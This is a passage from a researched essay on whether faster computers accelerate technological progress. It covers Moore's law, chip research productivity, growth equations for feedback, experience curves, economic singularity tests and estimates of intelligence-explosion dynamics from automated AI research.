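Several people close to the industry thought such expectations kept Moore's law going. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* quotes Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, as saying it is "really about people's belief system". Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1996, because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to the curve. Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, described managers who told their engineers to double performance in 18 months or lose their jobs.

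IBM led the hard disk industry from 1956 to 1991 and raised the density of its disks by about 25% a year, doubling it every three years. Smaller competitors then began to improve faster, and in 1990 IBM set a target of 60% a year. By the late 1990s, density was growing by more than 100% a year. The pace changed because competition made companies spend more and aim higher. Better computers may have helped, but they had been improving for decades without producing such a jump.

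In his Technium essay, Kevin Kelly doubts that belief is enough to explain exponential improvement. He notes that disk density was growing exponentially almost a decade before Moore's 1965 paper, and that DNA sequencing costs were falling exponentially while some reviewers still doubted it. He also asks why batteries and solar panels did not improve as fast, since investors would have been glad to believe in them too. Solar panels are now a poor example, because their prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s. But his point about timing is sound, and it also applies to chips. Component counts doubled every year before 1975, long before the roadmap existed, and growth slowed after about 2010 while the roadmap was still in force.

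Tuomi goes further and denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all. The irregular growth he found weakens the idea of a precise schedule. But a target can affect what companies do even when they miss it, and the statements by Moore and Odlyzko suggest that managers took this one seriously. The roadmap most likely coordinated suppliers and kept up the pressure, while physics and money determined which targets the industry could reach. This means that a regular pace is not evidence of feedback from better computers, though it doesn't rule out such feedback.

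### How much of the time is design?

Better computers can speed up the next generation of computers only where they do work that would otherwise delay it. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) says that chips "take years to design". Intel expected its Irish factory to start production in 2004, about two years after it announced the project. The table adds assumed round numbers for the other steps.

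| Step | Assumed time | How faster computers help |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and checking the chip | 2 years | a great deal, since most of the work uses software |
| Developing the manufacturing process | 4 years | partly, by replacing some experiments |
| Building and equipping the factory | 2 years | little |
| Making and testing the first chips | 6 months | little |
| Total | 8.5 years | |

On these assumptions, design takes about a quarter of the total. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to processors. If computers made design ten times faster, the total would fall from 8.5 years to 6.7, a speed-up of less than 1.3 times. Floorplanning is only part of design, and if it takes two months, eliminating it would save 2% of the total.

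In practice the steps overlap, which can reduce the benefit further. If engineers design the chip during the last two years of process development, even an instant design would not produce the first chips any sooner.

Process development therefore matters more, and it depends heavily on physical experiments. When a wafer takes three months to go through the factory, engineers can complete only eight full rounds in two years if each round builds on the last. They speed this up by testing a few steps at a time, running experiments in parallel, and using simulation to help choose which experiments to run. If computers made design ten times faster and also halved the time for process development, the total would fall to 4.7 years. But basic changes can take far longer than the times in the table. Toshiba researchers demonstrated a gate-all-around transistor in 1988, and Samsung began shipping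 such transistors only in 2022.

Faster design helps much more when a company uses an existing manufacturing process, as many makers of AI chips do. With two years of design and six months of production, a new chip takes 2.5 years. Designing ten times faster would cut this to about eight months, and the company could try new ideas much more often. But the chip would not have denser transistors, so its gains would have to come from better circuits.

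## How much research does each doubling take, and when would growth accelerate?

Better computers help engineers design chips, but each new generation of chips takes more research than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Growth would accelerate if better hardware added to research effort faster than the work got harder.

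### How to count chip researchers

In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate the number of chip researchers from spending, because nobody has a list of everyone who has worked on chips since 1971. They add up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divide each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. If the average income is $50,000, for example, a budget of $100 million counts as 2,000 researchers, even if the company spends part of it on equipment.

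Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew at a steady continuous rate of 35% a year, equivalent to 41% compounded annually. If research effort in 1971 is set to 1, each unit of effort that year produced 35 percentage points of growth. By 2014 effort had risen to 18, and each unit produced about 1.9 points. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

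Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but that rise was spread over about 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took on average only about 14% more research than the one before.

### Is the 18-fold figure right?

The result depends on which research counts. Companies such as IBM and Samsung do a lot of research unrelated to transistors, so Bloom and colleagues also tried weighting each company's research budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors.

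| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| All companies, weighted by patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory makers at half weight | 11-fold |
| Full budgets of chip companies, with conglomerates weighted by patents and then halved | 26-fold |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold |
| Intel and AMD, weighted by patents | 352-fold |

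The two largest figures are weak evidence about the difficulty of research. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its budget grew mainly because the company grew. The 8-fold estimate may be too low. Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's total in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so this method leaves out most of Intel's spending in later years, including spending on processor design.

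Missing data from the early years could also make the rise look too steep. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this risk and include companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Company accounts may still leave out research that governments or customers paid for. But the increase would disappear only if actual research effort in 1971 had been 18 times what they counted.

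The other half of the calculation, the growth rate, is an assumption. Nvidia's largest chips have doubled their transistor counts only about every three years since 2010. At that pace, research productivity would have fallen 27-fold instead of 18-fold. But chip research has also produced lower power use, faster connections to memory and many new kinds of chip. Transistor counts leave these out, so they may increasingly understate what the research achieved.

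Research productivity has risen enormously when measured by the absolute number of transistors added. With a doubling every two years, transistors per chip grew about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, so each researcher was adding some 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip by the end of that period. Bloom and colleagues instead count every doubling as the same amount of progress, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Percentage growth is the right measure for the argument about acceleration.

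The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found already accounts for the help researchers got from better computers. They convert all research spending, including spending on computing, into a number of researchers by dividing it by the current wage. They don't adjust for the fact that a dollar bought far more calculation in 2014 than in 1971, so any extra output from better design software appears as higher research productivity. Research productivity fell anyway, so the work must have become harder faster than better tools made it easier.

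### The price of a factory

Research budgets don't include the cost of building factories, which has also risen. Rock's law, named after early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Intel's Irish factory cost $2 billion in 2002. In 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. That is an 11-fold rise in 22 years, or a doubling about every six years. If the cost had doubled every four years, a factory would have cost about $90 billion by 2024. The comparison is rough, because the factories differ in size, the figures ignore inflation, and building in Arizona is expensive.

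Factory costs have risen much more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip, so they do not by themselves make each transistor more expensive, but they make it harder for companies to stay in the business. About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make them in large volumes. If competition drove much of the industry's past progress, as Moore and Moravec thought, having fewer competitors could slow future progress.

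### The threshold for acceleration

A simple equation, which Bloom and colleagues take from earlier work on economic growth, shows how strong feedback would have to be. Let A be the level of hardware, such as transistors per chip, S the research effort, and g the growth rate of A:

g = a × S × A^(−b)

Here a is a constant, and b measures how quickly research gets harder as hardware improves. If b were zero, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. If b is 0.2, a researcher can produce about 13% less growth after each doubling of A.

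The record gives an estimate of b, because g stays constant only if S grows as fast as A^b. Hardware grew at 35% a year and research effort at about 7%, so b = 7/35 = 0.2. Industry-wide estimates range from 0.14 to 0.22. Bloom and colleagues find a b of more than 3 for the rest of the economy, so chips are an unusually favourable case for acceleration.

Now suppose that research effort depends on the hardware itself, because better chips earn more money for research or do some of the work. If S = s × A^c, where s is a constant, then

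g = a × s × A^(c−b).

Growth speeds up when c is greater than b and slows down when c is smaller. In the table, growth starts at 35% a year and b is 0.2.

| c | Extra research effort per doubling of hardware | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 2.1 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years | 29 years |
| 0.2 | 15% | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years |
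| 0.3 | 23% | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 14 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.5 years | 2 months | 4 days | 3.6 years |

Kurzweil's simplest equations effectively set c equal to b, so they give a constant doubling time. If c is greater than b, hardware becomes infinite at a finite date, the outcome he rejected. With c at 0.3, this takes 29 years. The equation must stop being true before then, so it can describe only the beginning of such a process.

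Historically, research effort rose by about as much per doubling as in the row for c = 0.2, but better chips may not have caused all of that increase. Budgets also grew because the world economy grew, governments supported the industry, and other companies invented products that needed chips. If better chips caused only half the increase, c was 0.1, and growth stayed steady only because the other half had outside causes. In this model, steady growth with any outside help means c was below b. Past feedback in transistor counts was therefore at best just strong enough to maintain exponential growth on its own, and doubling times would have lengthened if outside support had stopped growing.

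### What the equation leaves out

In the model, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress, but in reality some of them duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues tested a version in which progress rises only with S^0.75, and found that research productivity then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. This lowers b to about 0.15. But extra research effort also adds less progress, so c would still have to exceed 0.2.

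It also treats people, computers and laboratory equipment as interchangeable, and assumes that research improves chips immediately. Most importantly, it assumes that b never changes. If transistors are approaching a physical limit, each further gain could take far more than 14% extra research, and a value of b estimated from 1971 to 2014 data would be too low.

### Exponential growth from experience

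Steady exponential progress can also come from growing production. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. This is the experience curve, also known as Wright's law. If x is cumulative production, then

cost = B × x^(−w),

where B is a constant and w sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a product costs $100 when a company has made 1,000 units, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. It will cost $80 after 2,000 units, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. In this example w is 0.32.

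The cost falls faster when production grows faster. If cumulative production doubles every year, the cost falls by 20% every year, which is exponential improvement at a constant rate. If the company makes the same 1,000 units every year, the next doublings take one year, two years and four years, and the improvement slows. More generally, if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate n, the cost falls exponentially at a rate w × n. Exponential progress in chips therefore requires only that production keep growing at a steady percentage rate, not that computers help design computers.

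Lower costs can increase production. If prices follow costs and ε is again the price elasticity of demand, sales are proportional to x^(wε). Production can then keep growing exponentially by itself if w × ε is 1, and growth accelerates if w × ε is higher. Reaching 1 takes an elasticity of 3.1 on a curve that cuts costs by 20% per doubling, but only 1.4 on one that cuts them by 40%. If demand is less responsive than this, growth slows unless people find new uses for the product, as they repeatedly did for chips.

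Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these ideas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, forecast the costs in later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year and forecasting distance.

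Wright's law produced the best forecasts. Moore's law, in the wider sense that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, was nearly as accurate. A rule that used only the current year's production did worse over short periods, which suggests that both accumulated experience and factory size matter. A formula from Nordhaus that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

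Wright's and Moore's laws performed so similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The measured steepness of each experience curve also matched the value calculated from the growth rates of cost and production. But when cost and production both change exponentially, the data cannot show whether growing production lowers costs or falling costs increase sales. Technologies whose production had stalled or shrunk would provide a better test, but the database had few of them.

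Exponential improvement is common among the 62 technologies, so Moore's law is not evidence of feedback peculiar to computers. Beer and offshore gas pipelines also became cheaper at roughly constant percentage rates, though more slowly than computing.

The test does not rule out acceleration. Nagy and colleagues did not include an accelerating law. Their series also cover only 10 to 39 years, far less than most of the series in their 2011 study, which did show rising growth rates. Forecasting errors also grow quickly. From data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a typical error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. A gradual change in the growth rate would be hard to see within a range that wide.

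### When AI does the research

Until recently, computers helped human researchers but could not replace them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI could differ by doing a larger share of the work. If the researchers are AIs running on chips, doubling computing power per dollar doubles the number of researchers a given budget can pay for, and c could approach 1.

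Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the extreme case in 1985. In his example, a community of AI researchers takes four years to double its own speed. Working twice as fast, it needs two years for the next doubling, then one year, then six months. An infinite number of doublings would take only eight years, and Solomonoff called that date the "infinity point". In the growth equation, this means c = 1 and b = 0. With the difficulty measured for chips, b = 0.2, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the infinity point comes only slightly later, after 9.4 years.

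In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky called the central question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI can improve by putting its gains in intelligence back into research. He counted Moore's law among the relevant evidence. But Moore's law was sustained by human researchers, whose brains did not get faster as their chips did, so it does not directly show what researchers running on those chips would achieve.

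Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note from the institute Forethought, estimate these returns for chips. They ask how many times the output doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and call this number r. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1. For a technology that grows steadily, r is 1/b, so a b of 0.2 gives an r of 5. Davidson and colleagues also start from about 5, based on computation per dollar, and adjust it several times:

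| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Recent estimate for all inputs to hardware research | about 5 |
| Only 60% of those inputs are human thinking, which AI could replace | about 3 |
| Better chips allow developers to train more capable AI as well as run more of it | about 6 |
| Easy improvements come first, so returns fall over time | about 4 |
| Chips are approaching fundamental limits | lower, but probably above 1 |

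They put the chance that AI-driven chip research alone would sustain acceleration at very roughly 65%, leaving out regulation and other human obstacles. The increase from 3 to 6 is a bold adjustment, but without it the same later reduction would still leave r at about 2, well above 1. The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that AI has taken over all the thinking involved in hardware research.

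Growth could accelerate before AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the economic rule that when a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how strongly output responds to it. If computing accounts for 10% of research spending, then 1% more computing raises research effort by about 0.1%. Applied to chips, this rule implies that with a constant budget, growth would start to accelerate once computing's share of research spending rose roughly 20 percentage points above its past average. The threshold is relative to the past average because the measured b already includes the help that computers gave in the past.

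This holds only if the extra computing does useful research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. The model therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Cheaper chips let us run more copies of an AI, but even a million copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. For example, an AI that is good at checking circuits would not necessarily be able to develop a better photoresist.

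Research may also expand too quickly for past growth to be a reliable guide. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the usual model, one can infer a future explosion from the past growth of technology and research inputs. Research inputs for chips grew by 7% a year, whereas an AI workforce might double in months. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplicated work when research expands that suddenly than when it grows over decades.

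### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

The best current estimate is for software. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that helps improve AI training methods while the supply of chips stays fixed. They leave a model that includes hardware research for later work. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

They assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles training efficiency, because both have recently tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

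The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

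The estimate does not rule out acceleration soon, because each additional point seems to be worth more than the last. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Hardware could also contribute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other fields. In that simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The simulation assumes more automation than exists today, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current strength of the feedback.

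### Factories, scarce inputs and physical limits

New chip designs add no computing power until someone manufactures them. Suppose Solomonoff's AI researchers still need four years of research for the first doubling, then two, then one, but each doubling also requires a new factory that takes two years to build. The first four doublings then take 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 years. Later doublings keep getting shorter but never take less than two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, and the first ten take 28 years in total instead of eight. Companies can shorten this by planning factories before the research is complete or by re-equipping old ones. But if some step always takes a fixed amount of time, the doubling time cannot fall below the length of that step.

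Robots might speed up construction as well. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider a future in which AI and robots build chip factories without human labour. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, so their number would grow exponentially, and any improvement in their design would make that growth accelerate. They put the chance of acceleration from chip production alone at roughly 80%, higher than for chip research, because doubling the number of robots and factories should at least double what they produce. But this scenario requires machines that can build and run an entire supply chain, including the lithography machines that only ASML now makes.

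The memory shortage of 2026 shows how slowly the present supply chain responds, even to very high prices. Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials. But innovators usually had years or decades to respond, and doublings that take only months would leave much less time to find substitutes or open mines.

Faster progress would also reach physical limits sooner. The energy a small transistor uses to switch could halve only about 14 more times before reaching Landauer's limit. Those halvings would take 28 years at one every two years, but less than four years at the pace in the c = 1 row of the growth table. Davidson and colleagues accept that returns eventually fall and that accelerating growth is always only one part of an S-curve. Their example is world population, which took 1,100 years to double after the year 0 but doubled in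 the 40 years between 1960 and 2000. Population growth has since slowed, mainly because people are having fewer children, and the United Nations expects the total to peak later this century without doubling again.

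## Does faster hardware speed up progress in other fields?

Faster computers have improved many other fields, but usually at a steady rather than accelerating pace. The most direct measurements come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which covers chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

### Exponential computing, linear gains

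For each field, they collected records of how well computer systems performed and how much computing power those systems used. They then fitted the equation

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power),

in which b is the gain from ten times as much computing power. An Elo rating measures a player's strength.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
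|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Differences in computing power account for 49 to 94% of the differences in performance. But each equal improvement in performance took ten times as much computing power as the last.

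For the US government's three-day temperature forecasts, the fitted line is

error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(C),

where C is computing power in billions of operations per second. At a C of one million, the error is 3.0 °F, which was the actual error in 2017. The forecasters' computing power grew by about 51% a year, or tenfold every 5.6 years. Between 1972 and 2017 it therefore grew tenfold about eight times, which should have reduced the error by 2.7 °F. The actual error fell by 2.8 °F, from 5.8 to 3.0.

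Removing another degree would require a thousandfold increase in computing power. That would take 17 years at the old growth rate, but more than 70 years at 10% a year.

More detailed weather forecasts require many times more computation. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box produces eight times as many. Looking further ahead in chess also multiplies the work. If each player always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million.

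Whether the gains count as linear depends partly on the scale, though. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about four. More computing power therefore made the odds of winning at chess grow exponentially, but computing power had to grow much faster than those odds.

The percentages are also weaker evidence of causation than they seem. Computing power, program quality and performance all rose over time. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, which had far less power than IBM's Deep Blue needed to beat him a few years later. Better algorithms must therefore account for much more of the progress in chess than the 12% that the equation leaves unexplained. The best evidence of causation comes from engineers'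 experiments. Weather forecasters, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast.

The results for protein folding and oil are the weakest. Only five of the protein-folding systems described in about 200 papers had usable figures on computing power. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies, but only BP had enough reliable data. They also estimate that without more computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year because the easy sites were running out. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. By their equation, that growth should have added about 230 points to the success rate, and the growing difficulty should have removed nearly 300. A success rate cannot change by that much, so the equation can hold only over part of the range.

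If the logarithmic relationship holds, exponential growth in computing power produces steady progress in these fields, and progress accelerates only with faster-than-exponential growth. A slowdown in hardware improvement also slows progress in these fields unless users spend more on computing, as they often have. In most of the five fields, the computing power used grew faster than its price fell.

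### What chips did for US productivity

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 3.4% a year from 1997 to 2004, compared with 1.6% in the periods before and after. At the faster rate, output per hour doubles in 21 years instead of 44. The faster growth coincided with some of the fastest falls in computer prices on record, so it is the best historical evidence that better chips can speed up a whole economy.

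Economists say computing contributes to economic growth in two ways. The industries that make chips and computers become more productive, and other companies buy more computing equipment for each worker. To estimate the second contribution, economists multiply the growth in equipment by the share of national income it earns. Conference Board figures cited by Thompson and colleagues imply that information and communications equipment earns only about 4% of GDP. Even if the amount of this equipment grows by 20% a year, it adds just 0.8 percentage points to annual economic growth.

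Byrne, Oliner and Sichel credit information technology with more than a third of US productivity growth since 1974. Earlier studies credit it with nearly all of the late-1990s improvement in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and equipment cannot explain.

Chips made the economy grow faster for a time, but they did not keep raising its growth rate. Productivity growth fell back to 1.6% in the mid-2000s, even though the computing power a dollar could buy was still growing by tens of percent a year.

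Recent productivity growth has been faster than in the 2010s but slower than in the boom. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a preliminary annual growth rate of 3.6% for the third quarter. Quarterly growth fluctuates a great deal, and over the full year the increase was 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

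Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He sees this as the beginning of a payoff from AI. His argument rests on continued economic growth and revised employment figures, which lowered the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that productivity can also rise when companies cut hours faster than output, as they did after the financial crisis. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. CSIS finds the recent pattern closer to 2009 than to the 1990s.

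AI use was also too limited in 2025 to explain much of the gain. By the middle of that year, workers used generative AI in only 5.7% of their hours, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If it made them 25% more productive in those hours, total output would see a one-time rise of about 1.4%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

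### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), Nordhaus asks what it would take for better computers to make the whole economy accelerate. His answer depends on how easily companies can replace labour and other inputs with computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose the price of computing halves relative to that of labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, companies use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so computing's share of their costs rises. As prices keep falling, that share approaches 100%. The economy then consists mostly of computers producing more computers, and its growth rate rises without limit. If the elasticity is 0.8, companies use only 1.7 times as much computing per worker, and its share of costs falls. Labour and materials then limit production, and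 further improvements in computing have less and less effect.

In Nordhaus's simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, the technology improves by 10% every year, the number of workers stays constant, and economic growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Steady exponential improvement in hardware would therefore be enough for an economic singularity if computers could replace everything else, without the rising rate of improvement that Kurzweil claims.

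Nordhaus also considers whether consumers shift their spending towards products that improve quickly. Using 89 categories of US spending since 1929, he finds that the categories with the fastest-falling prices have slightly declined as a share of spending. This has slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products gained share as a group, but not consistently across products.

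He then tests for six signs that the production side of the economy is approaching a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them and adds others. The table compares his results with the lab's 1 July 2026 assessment.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear, elasticity close to 1 | Not tested, hard to measure |
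| Productivity growth rises | No, total factor productivity grew fastest in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tested, could move either way |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
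| Productivity rises quickly outside information technology, in ways that official data on computing miss | No | Not tested, hard to measure |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus extends the trends in the two positive tests and finds that either would take about a century or more to reach that point. But extending a straight line is a poor way to date the event, because the process accelerates in the model. The productivity test also gives little early warning, since growth in the simulation stays modest for decades before rising sharply.

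The Stanford lab rates six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It finds no decisive evidence. Even the strong ratings do not show a recent change, because the lab compares each indicator with a range based on its behaviour before 2020 and deliberately counts the continuation of an old upward trend as evidence. Capital's share of income was already rising before modern AI. Labour's share of US output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. But Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement problems may explain much of capital's gain.

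### How typical is computing?

Many technologies improve exponentially, but few improve as fast as computing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, analysed cost data for 53 technologies. Their model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by the same average amount every year, plus or minus a random shock:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) − μ + shock.

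In Farmer and Lafond's model, the average rate of improvement, μ, differs between technologies but does not change over time. When they used the model to forecast costs that were already known, the errors followed the pattern it predicted. Steady exponential improvement therefore describes these technologies reasonably well without a general acceleration, though the random shocks could still hide a slow rise in μ.

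Average rates of improvement differ widely between technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites a study by Benson and Magee in which 28 technologies improved by 3% to 65% a year. Performance doubles in about 23 years at 3% and in about 1.4 years at 65%. Moore's law, at 41% a year, is towards the top of that range. All these technologies developed while computers were getting cheaper, so access to computing did not bring their rates close together.

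New drugs have become more expensive to develop while computing has become cheaper. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. They found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 it had fallen roughly 80-fold, even though reading DNA and testing chemical compounds had become far cheaper.

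Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations. A new drug has to improve on the good drugs already available, many of which are now cheap. Regulators demand more evidence of safety than they did in 1950. Companies also hired more people and relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of compounds against single proteins. Faster computers do little about the first two problems, and they can't shorten the time a treatment needs to work in a patient's body.

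Eroom's law is a clear case in which faster tools did not lead to faster progress overall, and medicine is one of the fields to which Kurzweil applied his law. Computers may still have helped, because drug research might have become even more expensive without them. The decline also stopped around 2010.

### Has innovation slowed down?

Some researchers have tried to measure technological progress as a whole by counting innovations. In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. He projected that by 2024 it would be as low as in the Dark Ages.

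Dividing by population has a large effect on this result. World population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005, so Huebner's rate would have fallen by nearly 80% even if the number of innovations per year had stayed the same. His method measures innovations per person, whereas Kurzweil's claim is about the total pace of change. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in chip research, where output grew exponentially while each researcher contributed less to the growth rate.

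Kurzweil objected that the list of innovations was arbitrary. Historians may also need decades to recognise which recent inventions were important, which makes the latest period look less innovative. The futurist John Smart replied that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where few people notice it. For example, a list might include the integrated circuit once and leave out the millionfold improvement that followed. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as transport speed and the cost of computation. This avoids arbitrary lists, but it gives a separate growth rate for each technology and no overall rate.

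The physicist Theodore Modis reached a conclusion similar to Huebner's with a different method. In 2002 he combined 13 lists of major events in the history of the universe, life and technology, and used the time between events to measure how quickly complexity was growing. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the data and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline.

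Kurzweil used Modis's collection of events in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence for acceleration. The same data can support either acceleration or Modis's S-curve, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it approaches its midpoint. Modis's curve also implies that the universe is about halfway through its life, and the spacing of events on lists that people compiled is weak evidence for such a large claim. Neither Huebner nor Modis provides good evidence that innovation has slowed, but their work shows that such lists are also weak evidence of acceleration.

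### AI after April 2024

AI is the strongest current case of faster hardware speeding up another field. It uses more computing power than almost any other activity, and its measured progress has recently accelerated. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates the speedup at 90%.

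The earlier rate is uncertain because few models from before 2023 have enough test results. Epoch's scores rose by 7.9 points a year from Google's GLaM in December 2021 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, but by only 4.2 points a year if measured from GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The rate after April 2024 is much better established, so AI progress probably did speed up, but the estimate of how much depends heavily on a few old models.

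Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the finding with four measures. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checks which best predicts the following six months. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the capabilities index, a collection of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete half the time). The best description was usually a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

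The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Computers can automatically check answers in mathematics and programming, so AI companies can train models in these fields by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

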